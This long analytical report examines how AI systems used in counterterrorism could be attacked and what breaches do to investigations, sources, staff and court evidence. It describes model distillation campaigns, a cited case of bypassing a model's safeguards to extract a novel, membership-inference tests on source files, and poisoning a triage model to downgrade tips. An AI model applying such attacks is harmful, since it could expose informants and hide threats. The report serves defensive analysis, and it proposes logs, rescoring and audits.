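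Real campaigns against commercial models are much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges with its Claude models between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic says Alibaba used the answers to train its Qwen models in reasoning and programming. This is one company's account of a competitor. The total is also a poor guide to how many queries it would take to imitate a triage model, which has a single narrow task and should need far fewer.

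### When the model isn't the secret

Agencies often use models that anyone can get. The FBI's language models come from cloud providers, and most of its image-sorting algorithms are open source, so Marsh's group could rent or download many of the same models without stealing anything. Weights that a company trained before the FBI had heard of Marsh contain nothing about his case.

The secrets are in what the agency adds to the model. Its standing prompt might list the signs of an urgent threat in plain English, which would save the group weeks of experiments with a copied model. Kiribuchi and colleagues treat prompt stealing as a separate type of attack. The search index can expose the case files themselves. A threshold is a single number, so an employee could reveal it in casual conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) says that some of developers' technical know-how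 can similarly leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

Anthropic's report contains good evidence that prompts can leak even when the model's weights are not stolen. According to the report, two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to belong to the Chinese military, had loaded surveillance data about a single person from an archive covering hundreds of cameras. Other requests came from engineers building a case management system for a Chinese police force, and some contained working credentials for a Russian government database. The attributions are Anthropic's own, but the mechanism is ordinary, because whoever runs a model receives everything that users type into it.

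The argument that weights hardly matter is much weaker for models that an agency trains itself. The FBI's tip-scoring model learned from the bureau's own reviewers, so no equivalent is for sale. A fine-tuned version of a public model is also worth stealing, because a thief can run it and the original on the same posts and compare the outputs to see what the agency's training changed.

### Getting the training data back

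Neal Ziring, a senior cybersecurity official at the National Security Agency, warned that if an agency trains a model on highly sensitive data, an attacker might query the model to extract facts about that data. SIGNAL Online quoted his remarks in a March 2022 article, which CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, reprinted.

Language models can memorise passages word for word, especially those repeated often in the training text. In 2023 Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training data. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safeguards and got it to reproduce about 96% of the first Harry Potter novel.

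An FBI report might appear in the training data only once, so it would be much harder to recover than that book, which is copied and quoted all over the internet. Details that staff copy from one report to the next, such as a source's code name or telephone number, are at greater risk. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) notes that memorisation often improves a model's performance, so developers can't simply remove all of it.

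A thief also has to work out whether the model's output is memorized or made up. If a stolen model's output identifies a member of Marsh's group as an informant, that claim may come from a file or may be plausible but made up. Anyone can check a passage of Harry Potter against the book, but the thief has no file to check the claim against.

Attackers can sometimes reconstruct faces too. In 2015 Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart used a face recognition model's confidence scores to produce a blurry portrait of a person the model had learned to recognise. Skilled volunteers then picked the right person from a line-up up to 95% of the time. The model had learned to tell only 40 people apart. A modern matching model trained on strangers has not learned the suspects' faces.

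### Testing whether someone is in a file

A thief who can't get a record out of a model may still be able to find out whether it went in. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. It works because a model tends to find text it was trained on more predictable than similar text it has never seen. The attacker measures the loss, or prediction error, on the record x, and compares it with the loss of a similar model that didn't train on x. He concludes that the record was in the training data if

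ℓ(x; θ₀) − ℓ(x; θ) > τ

where θ is the weights of the model under attack, θ₀ is the weights of the comparison model and τ is a cut-off he chooses. The comparison matters because some sentences are easy for any model to predict. Someone who has stolen the weights can calculate ℓ for any text he likes, whereas many commercial services hide the probabilities it requires.

If an agency trains a model only on the files of its human sources, anyone who learns that a person's file was in the training data also learns that the person is a source. Learning that a news article was in a model's training data rarely matters.

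Suppose a test detects 10% of the people who are in a source file and wrongly flags 0.1% of those who aren't. These rates are illustrative. If p is the chance that someone was in the file before the test, the chance after a positive result is

0.1p / (0.1p + 0.001(1 − p))

If an attacker tests everyone in a city of 100,000 people, of whom 100 are sources, p is 1 in 1,000. The test flags 10 of the sources and about 100 of the other residents, so a positive result is right only about 9% of the time. If Marsh's cell has ten members and knows that exactly one is an informant, p is 1 in 10 for each member before the test. A positive result from the same test raises it to about 92%, because the cell started with far fewer people to suspect.

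The cell would usually learn almost nothing, because the test misses the informant nine times out of ten. A negative result would lower its suspicion of a member only from 10% to about 9%.

Real attacks on large language models are usually much weaker. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan and colleagues (2024) found that in most settings the attacks barely beat guessing on models with up to 12 billion weights. Such models are trained on an enormous amount of text, most of it used only about once. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger attack that needs far more computing power. In practical settings, it still had less than a 70% chance of ranking a training text above one from outside the training data, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If a positive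 result were only twice as likely for the informant as for anyone else, it would raise the cell's suspicion from 10% to 18%.

Fine-tuning is more dangerous because the dataset is small and the model may train on it several times. *Membership Inference Attacks against Fine-tuned Large Language Models via Self-prompt Calibration* (Fu et al., 2024) reported that the same measure reached about 90% for models fine-tuned on public data. An attack on source files would be harder in at least one way. The cell knows its members' names but not the wording of the reports, so it would have to guess sentences close enough to the real ones. A former employee who knew how the agency writes such reports could help.

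The kind of file also affects what a positive result means. If the agency trained the model on suspects' files as well, a positive result about Marsh might show only that the FBI was investigating him. If the model was fine-tuned on source files alone, the same result would suggest that he was a source, so the theft of that model would do the most harm. No agency has publicly said that it trains models on such files. An agency could remove the risk by leaving source files out of training, or reduce it with differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any one record can affect a model.

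## What does a breach do to a counterterrorism investigation?

A breach can warn suspects, force police to arrest them early, expose human sources and staff, and make partner agencies wary of sharing information. If an intruder also changes data or scores, officers may chase false leads while a real threat waits for review. None of the precedents for this damage was an attack on AI, and most didn't involve a hacker. They are evidence of what can follow a breach, but not of how likely an AI system is to be breached.

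### When suspects find out

Surveillance works best when the suspect doesn't know about it. Suppose Marsh hears that his number is on a stolen list of FBI targets. He buys a new phone, leaves the chat group and stays away from the market. The agents can no longer intercept his calls and messages, and they can't tell whether he has dropped the plan or brought it forward. They can keep watching a man who is now hiding from them, or arrest him with whatever evidence they have.

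British police faced a similar choice in August 2004. Pakistan had secretly arrested Muhammad Naeem Noor Khan, an al-Qaeda computer expert, in mid-July. Khan agreed to keep emailing his contacts, which helped investigators identify them. The Washington Times (2004) reported that he was still sending these emails on August 2, the day The New York Times printed his name. American officials had been giving anonymous briefings to justify a terrorism alert.

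The next day British police arrested 13 people. They usually carry out such raids early in the morning, when suspects are at home, but this time they took some people from shops during the day and caught others after a car chase. Police sources acknowledged that they had moved more hastily than planned. The historian Juan Cole (2004) wrote in a blog post that month, *The Outing of Muhammad Naeem Noor Khan*, that five other members of the cell fled when they heard of Khan's arrest, and that police charged eight of the 13. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn also mentioned five further suspects.

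One of the arrested men was Dhiren Barot, whom reporters then knew as Abu Eisa al-Hindi. In the lecture *Learning from experience*, Peter Clarke (2007), head of the Metropolitan Police's counterterrorism command, explained the timing of Barot's arrest without mentioning the leak. He said police knew Barot was planning attacks but couldn't find out how far he had got, so they had to arrest him immediately. Both explanations may be true, because naming Khan would have made Barot harder to watch, but it is unsafe to blame the rush on the leak alone.

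At the time of the arrest, Clarke said, there was "not one shred of admissible evidence" against Barot. The police had up to 14 days to charge him or let him go, and they found enough evidence on the seized computers only at the very end of that period. Barot later pleaded guilty to conspiracy to murder and received a life sentence with a minimum of 40 years, which appeal judges cut to 30. The case survived the early arrest, but the police would have had to release him if the search had been slightly slower. AI that searches seized devices would be most useful under this kind of deadline, when police would also have the least time to check whether someone had tampered with the AI.

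In April 2009 Bob Quick, Britain's most senior counterterrorism officer, arrived in Downing Street carrying a note about Operation Pathway, and press photographs showed some of the text. Police arrested a dozen men in north-west England hours later, and Quick resigned the next day, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Britain's top anti-terror chief resigns amid security breach*.

How much time the police lost is still disputed. The home secretary told Parliament they had made the arrests a few hours earlier than planned (*Commons statement by the Home Secretary on Operation Pathway*, 2009). But security sources told The Independent that the raid planned for that night was "only one option" and that the real raid was possibly several weeks away. Lord Carlile, who reviewed terrorism laws for the government, agreed with the home secretary. In his report, as quoted by Amateur Photographer, he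 also said the early start affected where the police made the arrests, which may have increased community tension.

British prosecutors charged none of the men. They said there was no evidence of training, research or the purchase of explosives, according to Just Security. In a news report archived by News Sniffer, Carlile said that Quick's blunder over the photograph had nothing to do with the operation's problems. He said the police had not effectively sought specialist advice from prosecutors until about a week after the arrests.

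The United States later prosecuted one of the men, Abid Naseer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Al-Qaeda Operative Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison* describes him as the leader of a plan to bomb a crowded shopping centre in Manchester. If the police had planned to wait several more weeks, they might have found the evidence that British prosecutors lacked. If they lost only a few hours, the photograph probably made little difference to the case.

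### Human sources

Exposure is worse for a human source than for a suspect. Marsh can replace his phone, but the informant in his chat group can't undo having talked to the FBI.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025), which examines how the FBI protects itself against surveillance, describes the most serious precedent. In 2018, while the FBI was working on the case of Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, the leader of the Sinaloa drug cartel, someone connected to the cartel told an FBI agent that the cartel had hired a hacker. The hacker watched people going in and out of the US embassy in Mexico City and identified several of interest to the cartel, including an FBI official stationed there.

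He then used the official's phone number to track the phone's location and its incoming and outgoing calls. According to the FBI, he also used the city's cameras to follow the official and identify the people he met. The case agent said the cartel used this information to intimidate and, in some cases, kill potential sources and cooperating witnesses. The audit gives no names or death toll, so the claim about the killings rests on the agent's account.

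The hacker combined records that other organisations held, much as the FBI's own software connects records about suspects. The published account doesn't mention him entering any FBI computer. In an even simpler case from the same audit, the head of an organised crime family suspected an employee of informing for the FBI, so he searched the call log of the employee's phone for numbers connected to the police.

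Marsh's group could do something similar with a stolen list of an agent's calls. The group would only have to compare the numbers on the list with its members' numbers. This is much more reliable than testing a stolen model for a source's file, which in the earlier example missed the informant nine times out of ten. A match wouldn't prove that a member was an informant, because people sometimes call the FBI for innocent reasons, but a violent group may act on it anyway.

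In April 2024, hackers stole the telephone company AT&T's records of calls and texts that customers had made between May 1 and October 31, 2022. Fortune's *FBI has warned agents it believes hackers stole their call logs* (2025), a Bloomberg report, describes an internal document about the theft. The records showed which numbers were in contact but not what anyone said, and they didn't include messages on encrypted apps. The theft worried the FBI, which assumed that the hackers had data from every device on its AT&T service for public safety agencies.

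By June its security team had found numerous confidential sources whom the data could link to particular agents. The Justice Department twice let AT&T delay telling the public about the breach, and the FBI used that time to work out which sources had called or texted agents during those six months. It also reminded some agents to contact informants only by approved covert methods, which suggests that some had not been doing so.

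A person who had seen a sample of the data confirmed that it contained at least one agent's call log. The FBI wouldn't say whether the theft had compromised any source or investigation. The exposure is well documented, but it is unclear whether any informant was harmed.

An agency can also lose sources whose names were never in the stolen data, because the breach scares them off. Another member of Marsh's group might be willing to talk until he reads that hackers have the FBI's call records. Nobody can count the people who decided not to come forward, so this may be the largest harm from such a breach or a very small one.

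### Partner agencies

Clarke said in 2007 that almost all British terrorism prosecutions had begun with intelligence from overseas, from the intelligence agencies or from technical surveillance. If a foreign service stops trusting the police and withholds intelligence, a case may therefore never start. The police might not notice, because they wouldn't know what the service had withheld.

Europol, the European Union's police agency, depends heavily on information from member states. In 2016 the Dutch television programme Zembla obtained more than 700 pages of confidential Europol files, according to DutchNews.nl (2016). The files covered 54 investigations, mostly from 2006 to 2008, and contained hundreds of names and phone numbers of people with suspected links to terrorism. A Europol employee had broken the rules by taking the files home and copying them to a backup drive connected to the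 internet.

The drive had no password, and the reporters found it with a search engine for internet-connected devices, according to Help Net Security's *Europol terrorism investigations data found exposed online*. Some of the files were about undisclosed investigations. That December, a minister told the European Parliament (2016) that Europol had learned of the problem on September 22, when the former employee reported that someone had contacted her.

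The Associated Press's *EU police agency blames human error for data security breach* (2016) warned that the breach could undermine member states' faith in Europol. That fear is reasonable, but the available figures neither confirm nor refute it. Europol (2017) reported that it supported 127 counterterrorism operations in 2016, up from 86 the year before, and described a significant increase in national authorities' trust. However, the leak became public only at the end of November, and several large attacks in Europe had given countries a strong reason to cooperate whatever they thought of Europol's security.

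A cautious partner may also keep sharing intelligence but leave out details. Suppose a foreign service knows that a man named Marsh received money from a particular account. It might tell the FBI only that someone in the city is getting money from abroad. An experienced agent could still use that hint, but software that connects records by name or account number would have nothing to match.

### Staff

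On August 8, 2023, the Police Service of Northern Ireland answered a freedom of information request with a spreadsheet that contained hidden data on all 9,483 officers and staff. The data included their surnames, initials, ranks and roles, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police force issued with £750k fine for "serious" data breach*. It also included their locations and departments, according to Jacques (2026) in *Data breach compensation offer 'is major progress', says PFNI*.

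Six days later, the police said they assumed dissident republicans had the file. These small armed groups reject the peace settlement and have attacked police officers, some of whom hide their job even from friends and neighbours.

The public figures for the cost differ because some are for money spent and others are forecasts:

| Cost | Amount |
|---|---|
| Home security payments of up to £500 each | £3.4 million |
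| Fine from the data protection regulator | £750,000 |
| Compensation paid by May 2026 | More than £40 million |
| Sum the Northern Ireland government set aside | £119 million |
| Earlier estimate of the possible total | £240 million |

The figure for home security comes from Echo Live's *PSNI fined more than €900,000 for 'egregious' data breach*. In Police Professional's *More than £40m paid to officers and staff over PSNI data breach* (2026), a law firm representing many of the claimants says that more than 5,000 people had accepted £7,500 each and that several hundred claims were still open. The first three rows total at least £44 million, excluding legal fees. The £119 million comes from Police Professional's *Data breach deal brings 'Christmas relief' for PSNI officers*, and the highest estimate comes from Echo Live's *PSNI facing £750,000 fine over data breach*.

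The police would owe most of this money even if no terrorist ever opened the file, because the payments compensate people for being exposed and living with the fear. The effect on investigations is harder to estimate in money. An officer whose name and department are public may no longer be able to follow suspects or work undercover, and training a replacement can take years. The staff records that criminals stole from the FBI in 2026 could cause the same problem, and they also expose home addresses and family details.

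### False leads and missed threats

An intruder who can change data can also waste officers' time. Suppose someone adds false records that link Marsh to 30 strangers. If two officers need three days to rule out each stranger, the checks take 180 officer-days, or about ten months of one officer's work. Some of the officers doing the checks may come from the team that was watching Marsh.

There is no public case of a hacker doing this to a terrorism investigation, but a hoax had much the same effect on a murder inquiry. In 1978 and 1979 a man sent letters and a tape in which he claimed to be the serial killer known as the Yorkshire Ripper. Senior detectives believed him and used his north-eastern accent to rule out suspects. The real killer, Peter Sutcliffe, came from Bradford and didn't have that accent. Police interviewed him both before and after the tape arrived, and he killed three more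 women before they caught him.

Without touching any police records, the hoaxer persuaded detectives to use a false test that made accurate information about Sutcliffe look less important. An attacker who poisoned a triage model would be trying to make every tip about his group look less important too.

Much can depend on a single decision to give a tip low priority. On January 5, 2018, a woman warned the FBI's tip line that Nikolas Cruz had guns, wanted to kill people and might attack a school. Staff closed the tip without sending it to the Miami field office, and 40 days later Cruz killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland, Florida. The FBI admitted that its staff had not followed procedure. In 2022 the Justice Department agreed to pay survivors and victims' families about $127.5 million.

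A tampered score could have the same result as the failure over the Parkland tip, and the examiner might see only a tip that didn't look urgent. Nobody has suggested that hackers or AI played a part in Parkland, where people misjudged the tip. An agency that switched off a suspect model and relied on human judgement alone would therefore still miss some threats.

### Leaks compared with silent corruption

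An agency can often work out when a leak happened and what it exposed. The FBI knew which phones were affected in the AT&T breach, what type of records the hackers had, and that the records covered six months of 2022. Listing every source who had been in contact with those phones and deciding how to protect each one was a large but finite job. The Northern Irish police also knew exactly whose details were in their leaked spreadsheet.

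Finding out who has seen the leaked material is usually harder. Europol's deputy director of operations said the leak had not affected ongoing investigations, but Help Net Security reports that Europol couldn't be sure that only the reporters had opened the files. Staff can restore a deleted record, but they can't undo a leak, such as one that exposes an informant's phone number.

Silent corruption means that someone has changed data, scores or a model without anyone noticing. Suppose a technician discovers that an intruder lowered the score of the shopkeeper's call about Marsh. The agency can correct that score in seconds, but it doesn't know how many others the intruder changed, because altered scores look the same as untouched ones.

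The agency has to doubt every score from the period when the intruder might have had access, even though nearly all of them may be right. This includes high scores as well as low ones, because the intruder may have raised some to send officers after innocent people. If other software used the scores, or an examiner closed a case because of one, the agency has to doubt those results too.

An attacker could cause some of this damage just by lying. If a criminal group claims to have altered 50 terrorism records, an agency with good logs can check. Otherwise, it has to choose between an expensive search and the risk of ignoring a true warning. The FBI has already accused ShinyHunters of exaggerating what it stole, so it is plausible that such a group would bluff about altering records.

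### The cost of checking old results

Suppose an agency discovers that an intruder may have had access to its triage model for 90 days. The model scored 4,000 tips a day, slightly fewer than the FBI's tip line receives, and a person needs ten minutes to check each one:

4,000 × 90 = 360,000 tips

360,000 × 10 minutes = 60,000 hours

At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 33 years of work for one person, or four months for a team of 100. The ten minutes is an assumption, and a thorough check that included phone calls and database searches would take much longer. Meanwhile, 4,000 new tips arrive every day, and an agency that needs a triage model probably can't easily spare the staff for all this reading.

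A random sample can show cheaply whether the damage is widespread. Checking 300 tips takes 50 hours. If the intruder changed 1% of all scores, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

But an intruder who only wants to protect Marsh might change 20 of the 360,000 scores. The same sample would have less than a 2% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, staff would have to check about 50,000 tips, which would take more than 8,000 hours. A clean sample is therefore good evidence against widespread corruption but almost no evidence against a small, targeted change.

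Logs help more with targeted changes. If the login records show that the intruder had access on only nine of the 90 days, the number of doubtful tips falls to 36,000 and the work to 6,000 hours. If a separate log records every change to a score, staff can check just the scores that changed. Both methods work only if the intruder couldn't edit the logs, which is a good reason to keep them on a different system.

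The agency can save more time if it has kept the original tips and a copy of the model from before the intrusion. A computer can use that copy to rescore all 360,000 tips and list those whose scores change. If 600 scores change, staff can read those tips in 100 hours.

Rescoring won't reveal a change to the text of a tip, because the clean model would be scoring the altered text too. It also fails if the attacker poisoned the training data, since the saved copy may contain the same backdoor. A retrained model would avoid that problem, but it would score some tips differently from the old one for reasons unrelated to the attack.

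Staff should probably start by checking recent low-scoring tips that mention weapons, targets or dates. If Marsh plans to attack next month, a tip about him from last week is still useful. A tip from three months ago may concern an attack that has already happened or a plan that someone has abandoned. However, staff can't estimate how common the tampering was from a sample chosen this way.

None of this checks the decisions people made because of the scores. An examiner may have closed an assessment, and an agent may have told a partner agency that a suspect was harmless. To find those decisions, the agency needs provenance records showing which scores each one relied on. Without these records, staff could correct every score and still leave Marsh's case closed.

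### How much of the damage can anyone prove?

Agencies rarely publish their damage assessments, and they have a decent reason. An assessment of the AT&T theft that listed the affected sources would be more dangerous than the stolen records, because the hackers would no longer have to analyze the records to identify those sources. But secrecy means outsiders have to take officials' word for how bad a breach was.

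Sceptics can point to cases in which officials seem to have exaggerated the harm from a leak. In 2010, after WikiLeaks published tens of thousands of US military reports from Afghanistan, Admiral Mike Mullen, the top US military officer, said that the group might already have blood on its hands. Three years later Robert Carr, the retired general who had led the Pentagon's review of the damage, testified at the trial of the soldier who leaked the files and couldn't name anyone killed because of them. Some deaths in remote villages may never have been reported to the Pentagon, but Mullen had no evidence of any when he spoke.

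Clarke's lecture has a similar weakness. He said that leaks had compromised investigations and, in the worst cases, put lives at risk, but his one detailed example involved fairly modest harm. Someone leaked key details of a Birmingham investigation on the morning of the arrests, which he said damaged the plan for questioning the suspects and raised community tensions. He wouldn't list his other examples, perhaps wisely, because he feared lending credence to the leaks.

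Officials can also have reasons to play down a breach, especially when their own agency caused it. According to IBTimes UK's *Europol data breach by former agent leaks 'historical' data*, Europol said there was "no indication" that the exposed files had jeopardised an investigation and stressed that the data were about ten years old. The files' age makes serious harm less likely. But a suspect who had found his name on an unprotected home drive would have had no reason to tell Europol, so the lack of any indication is weak evidence that no investigation was harmed.

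Even with every secret file, an investigator would have to guess what would have happened without the breach. In the Khan case, CBS News' *Feds: We Disrupted Al Qaeda Plans* relayed a Newsweek report in which a British source said the Americans had "compromised an ongoing surveillance operation" that could have revealed more about al-Qaeda. Condoleezza Rice, then the US national security adviser, answered that the government had a duty to warn people about specific threats. Public warnings can save lives, though it is hard to see why this one had to name Khan.

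The sceptics are right that much of the claimed damage is unproven, and some of it is probably overstated. This is a better reason for agencies to publish more information than for anyone to assume that breaches are harmless. A few years after a breach, an agency could publish totals without naming anyone, such as the numbers of sources it had to move, arrests it brought forward and investigations it dropped. These figures wouldn't show what would have happened without the breach, but they would show whether it had forced the agency to act.

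Secrecy can weaken an agency's own assessment too. After the inspector general criticised the FBI's defences against surveillance in 2022, the bureau set up a team to identify its weaknesses. When the auditors asked for the team's analysis, they received a single page of general points with no explanations. The FBI later said the page was only an outline.

The FBI's counterintelligence division had already produced a much more thorough study, *Anatomy of a Case*, of how surveillance data could expose a typical investigation. Few people had received the study because it was so sensitive. The office in charge of the new team didn't know it existed until the auditors asked about it.

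## Can evidence from a compromised system still be used in court?

Evidence from a compromised system can usually still be used in the United States and England, because most of what AI contributes to a case never reaches the jury. Police use a face match to decide where to look, and prosecutors then rely on the witnesses, messages and objects that the police found. A compromise damages a case more when the altered data are the evidence, or when police used them to justify a search. Courts have plenty of experience with faulty databases and disputed recordings but almost none with attacks on AI, so lawyers would have to apply older rules to these attacks.

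### Leads and evidence

Police use a lead to find a suspect, and prosecutors use evidence to prove the charge in court. Suppose a face-matching system identifies Marsh as the man filmed photographing the barriers at a street market. If agents then find his car park ticket and a friend who was with him, prosecutors can leave the match out of the trial. If they have nothing else, and a technician tells the jury that the software matched Marsh to the footage, the match is evidence, and anyone who tampered with the system has also tampered with the evidence against him.

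A lead can also help police get a search warrant. A judge needs only probable cause to approve a search, and a false match may supply part of it. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the US Supreme Court considered a similar problem, though without hackers or AI. Police in Alabama had arrested a man because a neighbouring county's database still listed a warrant that a court had withdrawn months earlier. They found drugs and a gun on him. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence by five votes to four, because the mistake was isolated carelessness that excluding the evidence would do little to deter. But the majority said it would have excluded the evidence if the police had been reckless in maintaining the database or had knowingly made false entries.

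A hacker's false entry isn't police misconduct, so on this reasoning a defendant would have to show that the agency was reckless about security. An agency that had left a known weakness unfixed for years would have difficulty denying that.

### Proving that a record is genuine

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must show that it is what they say it is. The standard is low, so a judge who doubts a recording must still let the jury hear it if a reasonable juror could find it genuine. Under Rule 902(13), a qualified person can vouch for a computer's output in a written certificate instead of testifying.

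These rules offer little protection against corrupted records. An agent can authenticate a printout by truthfully swearing that it came from the FBI's database, even if an intruder falsified the entry the night before. The defence can still object that the information is unreliable, but it needs a reason to suspect that.

Chain of custody is the record of everyone who has held an item and what they did with it. For a seized laptop, an examiner copies the drive and calculates a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the copy. A matching hash at trial shows that the copy hasn't changed since the examiner made it, but not who wrote the files before then. American judges usually treat a gap in the chain as a reason for the jury to give the item less weight, and exclude the item only if the gap is serious.

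The committee of judges and lawyers that drafts the federal evidence rules is working on a stricter test for deepfakes, which are convincing fakes made with AI. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out the draft, Rule 901(c). A party who says that generative AI fabricated an item would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to agree. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. The draft applies only to fabrication by generative AI, so it wouldn't help a defendant whose record an intruder had edited by hand.

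The committee doesn't think that courts need this rule yet. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only 15 of the 931 federal judges who replied to a survey had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. The survey couldn't count fakes that nobody noticed, and it turned up one case that is close to counterterrorism work. A confidential informant gave the government fabricated recordings, and a person in Texas was under indictment until prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason on the public docket. The court proceedings made the fakes public only later, at the informant's own sentencing for obstructing justice, and it is still unclear whether AI played any part in making them.

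### The proposed Rule 707

A genuine printout from an AI system can still be wrong. When an expert relies on AI, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the expert's methods are reliable. But that check may not apply if the witness is a technician who, in the committee's phrase, merely "pressed the button". Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, writes in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

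The committee proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. AI output offered without an expert would have to meet the same tests as an expert's opinion. It would have to rest on sufficient facts or data and come from reliable methods, reliably applied to the case. A revised draft from May 2026 would ordinarily require an expert to explain the system, but in exceptional cases a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

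The draft's explanatory note doesn't include tampering in its list of problems, but an attack would matter most to the requirement of sufficient facts or data. For example, a face-matching algorithm's good result in a published test doesn't show whether someone later swapped two names in the FBI's collection. Under the note, judges should also consider what records the system keeps and whether anyone can reproduce the output. Those checks would be much more useful after an intrusion.

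The proposed federal Rule 707 isn't in force and may never be. The committee took public comments until February 2026, and in May it decided to consult technology experts before going further. The committee above it also declined to act in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI project. Utah's own Rule 707, on machine-generated evidence, took effect on March 6, 2026, according to Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026), but it doesn't bind federal courts, which hear most terrorism cases.

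Commenters on the federal proposal disagreed about whether it addresses a real problem. One witness searched the case law in January 2026 and found no attempt to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert, according to the U.S. Courts' *Jan 15 Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that AI evidence was already reaching courts without experts, especially in criminal cases. Both can be right, because AI evidence includes face matching, which isn't generative AI, and because a search of published rulings misses the many cases that end in a guilty plea.

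### The English presumption about computers

English courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that the computer was operating properly. Parliament repealed that section on the recommendation of the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, and the courts returned to the presumption.

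Between 1999 and 2015, courts used faulty computer evidence to convict more than 900 people who ran local post offices of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to the Law Gazette. The accounting system, Horizon, had shown shortfalls that were often not real. In 2019 a High Court judge found that staff at Fujitsu, which built Horizon, could change branch accounts remotely without the branch knowing, which the Post Office had long denied. Nobody had hacked Horizon, but the defendants had to prove it was wrong when only their accusers could inspect it, and someone accused on the basis of a hacked system faces much the same difficulty.

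The UK government began a review in January 2025 with *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Ministers worried that trials would slow down if prosecutors had to prove that every device works. PROBabLE Futures (2025), an academic project, suggested separating recordings of what people did from a program's own output. Marsh's text messages would belong to the first group and a face match to the second. This seems a sensible way to avoid a hearing about every phone, though someone can alter a message too.

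In March 2026, members of the House of Lords proposed replacing the presumption that computers work correctly. Under their proposal, if the defence raised a reasonable challenge, the court would have to be satisfied that the computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot said that France, Germany and India were all stricter than England and that their criminal courts had "not ground to a halt" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The sponsors withdrew the proposal because they expected the government to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead.

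Changing those rules may have limited effect. In June the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes them, said the rules couldn't determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that (*Meeting on Friday 12th June, 2026*, 2026). The presumption about computers also comes from the common law. If the same reasoning applies, new rules could make prosecutors reveal more about their systems but couldn't abolish the presumption.

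A defendant can already defeat the presumption with evidence of an intrusion. An agency's announcement that the system that produced the evidence was breached is a good start. A silent change to the system is much harder to prove. Parallel Parliament records that Baroness Kidron asked in the same debate how anyone could contest a system's output without proper access to the system.

### The Bhima Koregaon case

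India's stricter rules haven't settled its best-known dispute over computer evidence. On January 1, 2018, Dalits, who are at the bottom of the Hindu caste system, gathered at Bhima Koregaon, a village near Pune, to mark the anniversary of a battle. Violence broke out, and one person died. Police in Pune blamed speeches at a meeting the day before and said a banned Maoist party was behind the meeting.

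Police and the National Investigation Agency (NIA), which took over in 2020, arrested 16 lawyers, academics, writers and activists under the Unlawful Activities (Prevention) Act, India's main anti-terrorism law. Much of the case was based on letters that police said they had found on seized computers. One letter, from activist Rona Wilson's laptop, appeared to discuss assassinating Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

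Wilson's lawyers sent a copy of the drive to Arsenal Consulting, a digital forensics company in Massachusetts. In February 2021, Arsenal reported that an attacker had controlled the laptop for 22 months before police seized it. The attacker had got in after Wilson opened a file sent from another activist's email account, and had then put ten incriminating letters in a hidden folder. Arsenal found no sign that anyone had opened the letters on that laptop. Some had been created with a newer version of Microsoft Word than the one Wilson had.

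Later reports described more planted files on Wilson's laptop and others on the computer of Surendra Gadling, a lawyer. Arsenal also examined a copy of Jesuit priest Stan Swamy's drive and found more than 40 planted documents. It said the attacker had tried to erase the traces the night before police seized the computer, which suggests the attacker knew they were coming. Swamy had died in custody in July 2021, aged 84, while seeking bail on medical grounds.

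The NIA rejected these findings. It said that a government-approved laboratory had found no malware on Wilson's laptop and that the agency had plenty of other evidence. In court it argued that Arsenal's report wasn't part of the prosecution's case file and that any dispute about it should be resolved at trial.

Arsenal worked for the defence, and no prosecutor has cross-examined its staff at a trial. But it published detailed technical reasons for its findings, and outside experts consulted by The Washington Post found its first report sound. Arsenal didn't name the attacker. In 2022 Wired reported that researchers at the security company SentinelOne had connected the hacking to the Pune police. Someone had added a recovery email address and phone number to several of the activists' hacked accounts, and both led to a police official involved in the case. This is serious evidence of police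 involvement, though no court has tested it.

The accused have mostly won bail for other reasons. In July 2023 the Supreme Court released two of them, Vernon Gonsalves and Arun Ferreira, partly because the letters cited against them came from other people's devices and had little value as proof. The court didn't decide whether anyone had planted the letters. The Bombay High Court released Wilson in January 2025 after more than six years, noting that the trial court hadn't yet framed charges and that prosecutors had listed more than 300 witnesses. It released Hany Babu, an academic, that December. The trial still hadn't begun by then, and no court had ruled on Arsenal's findings.

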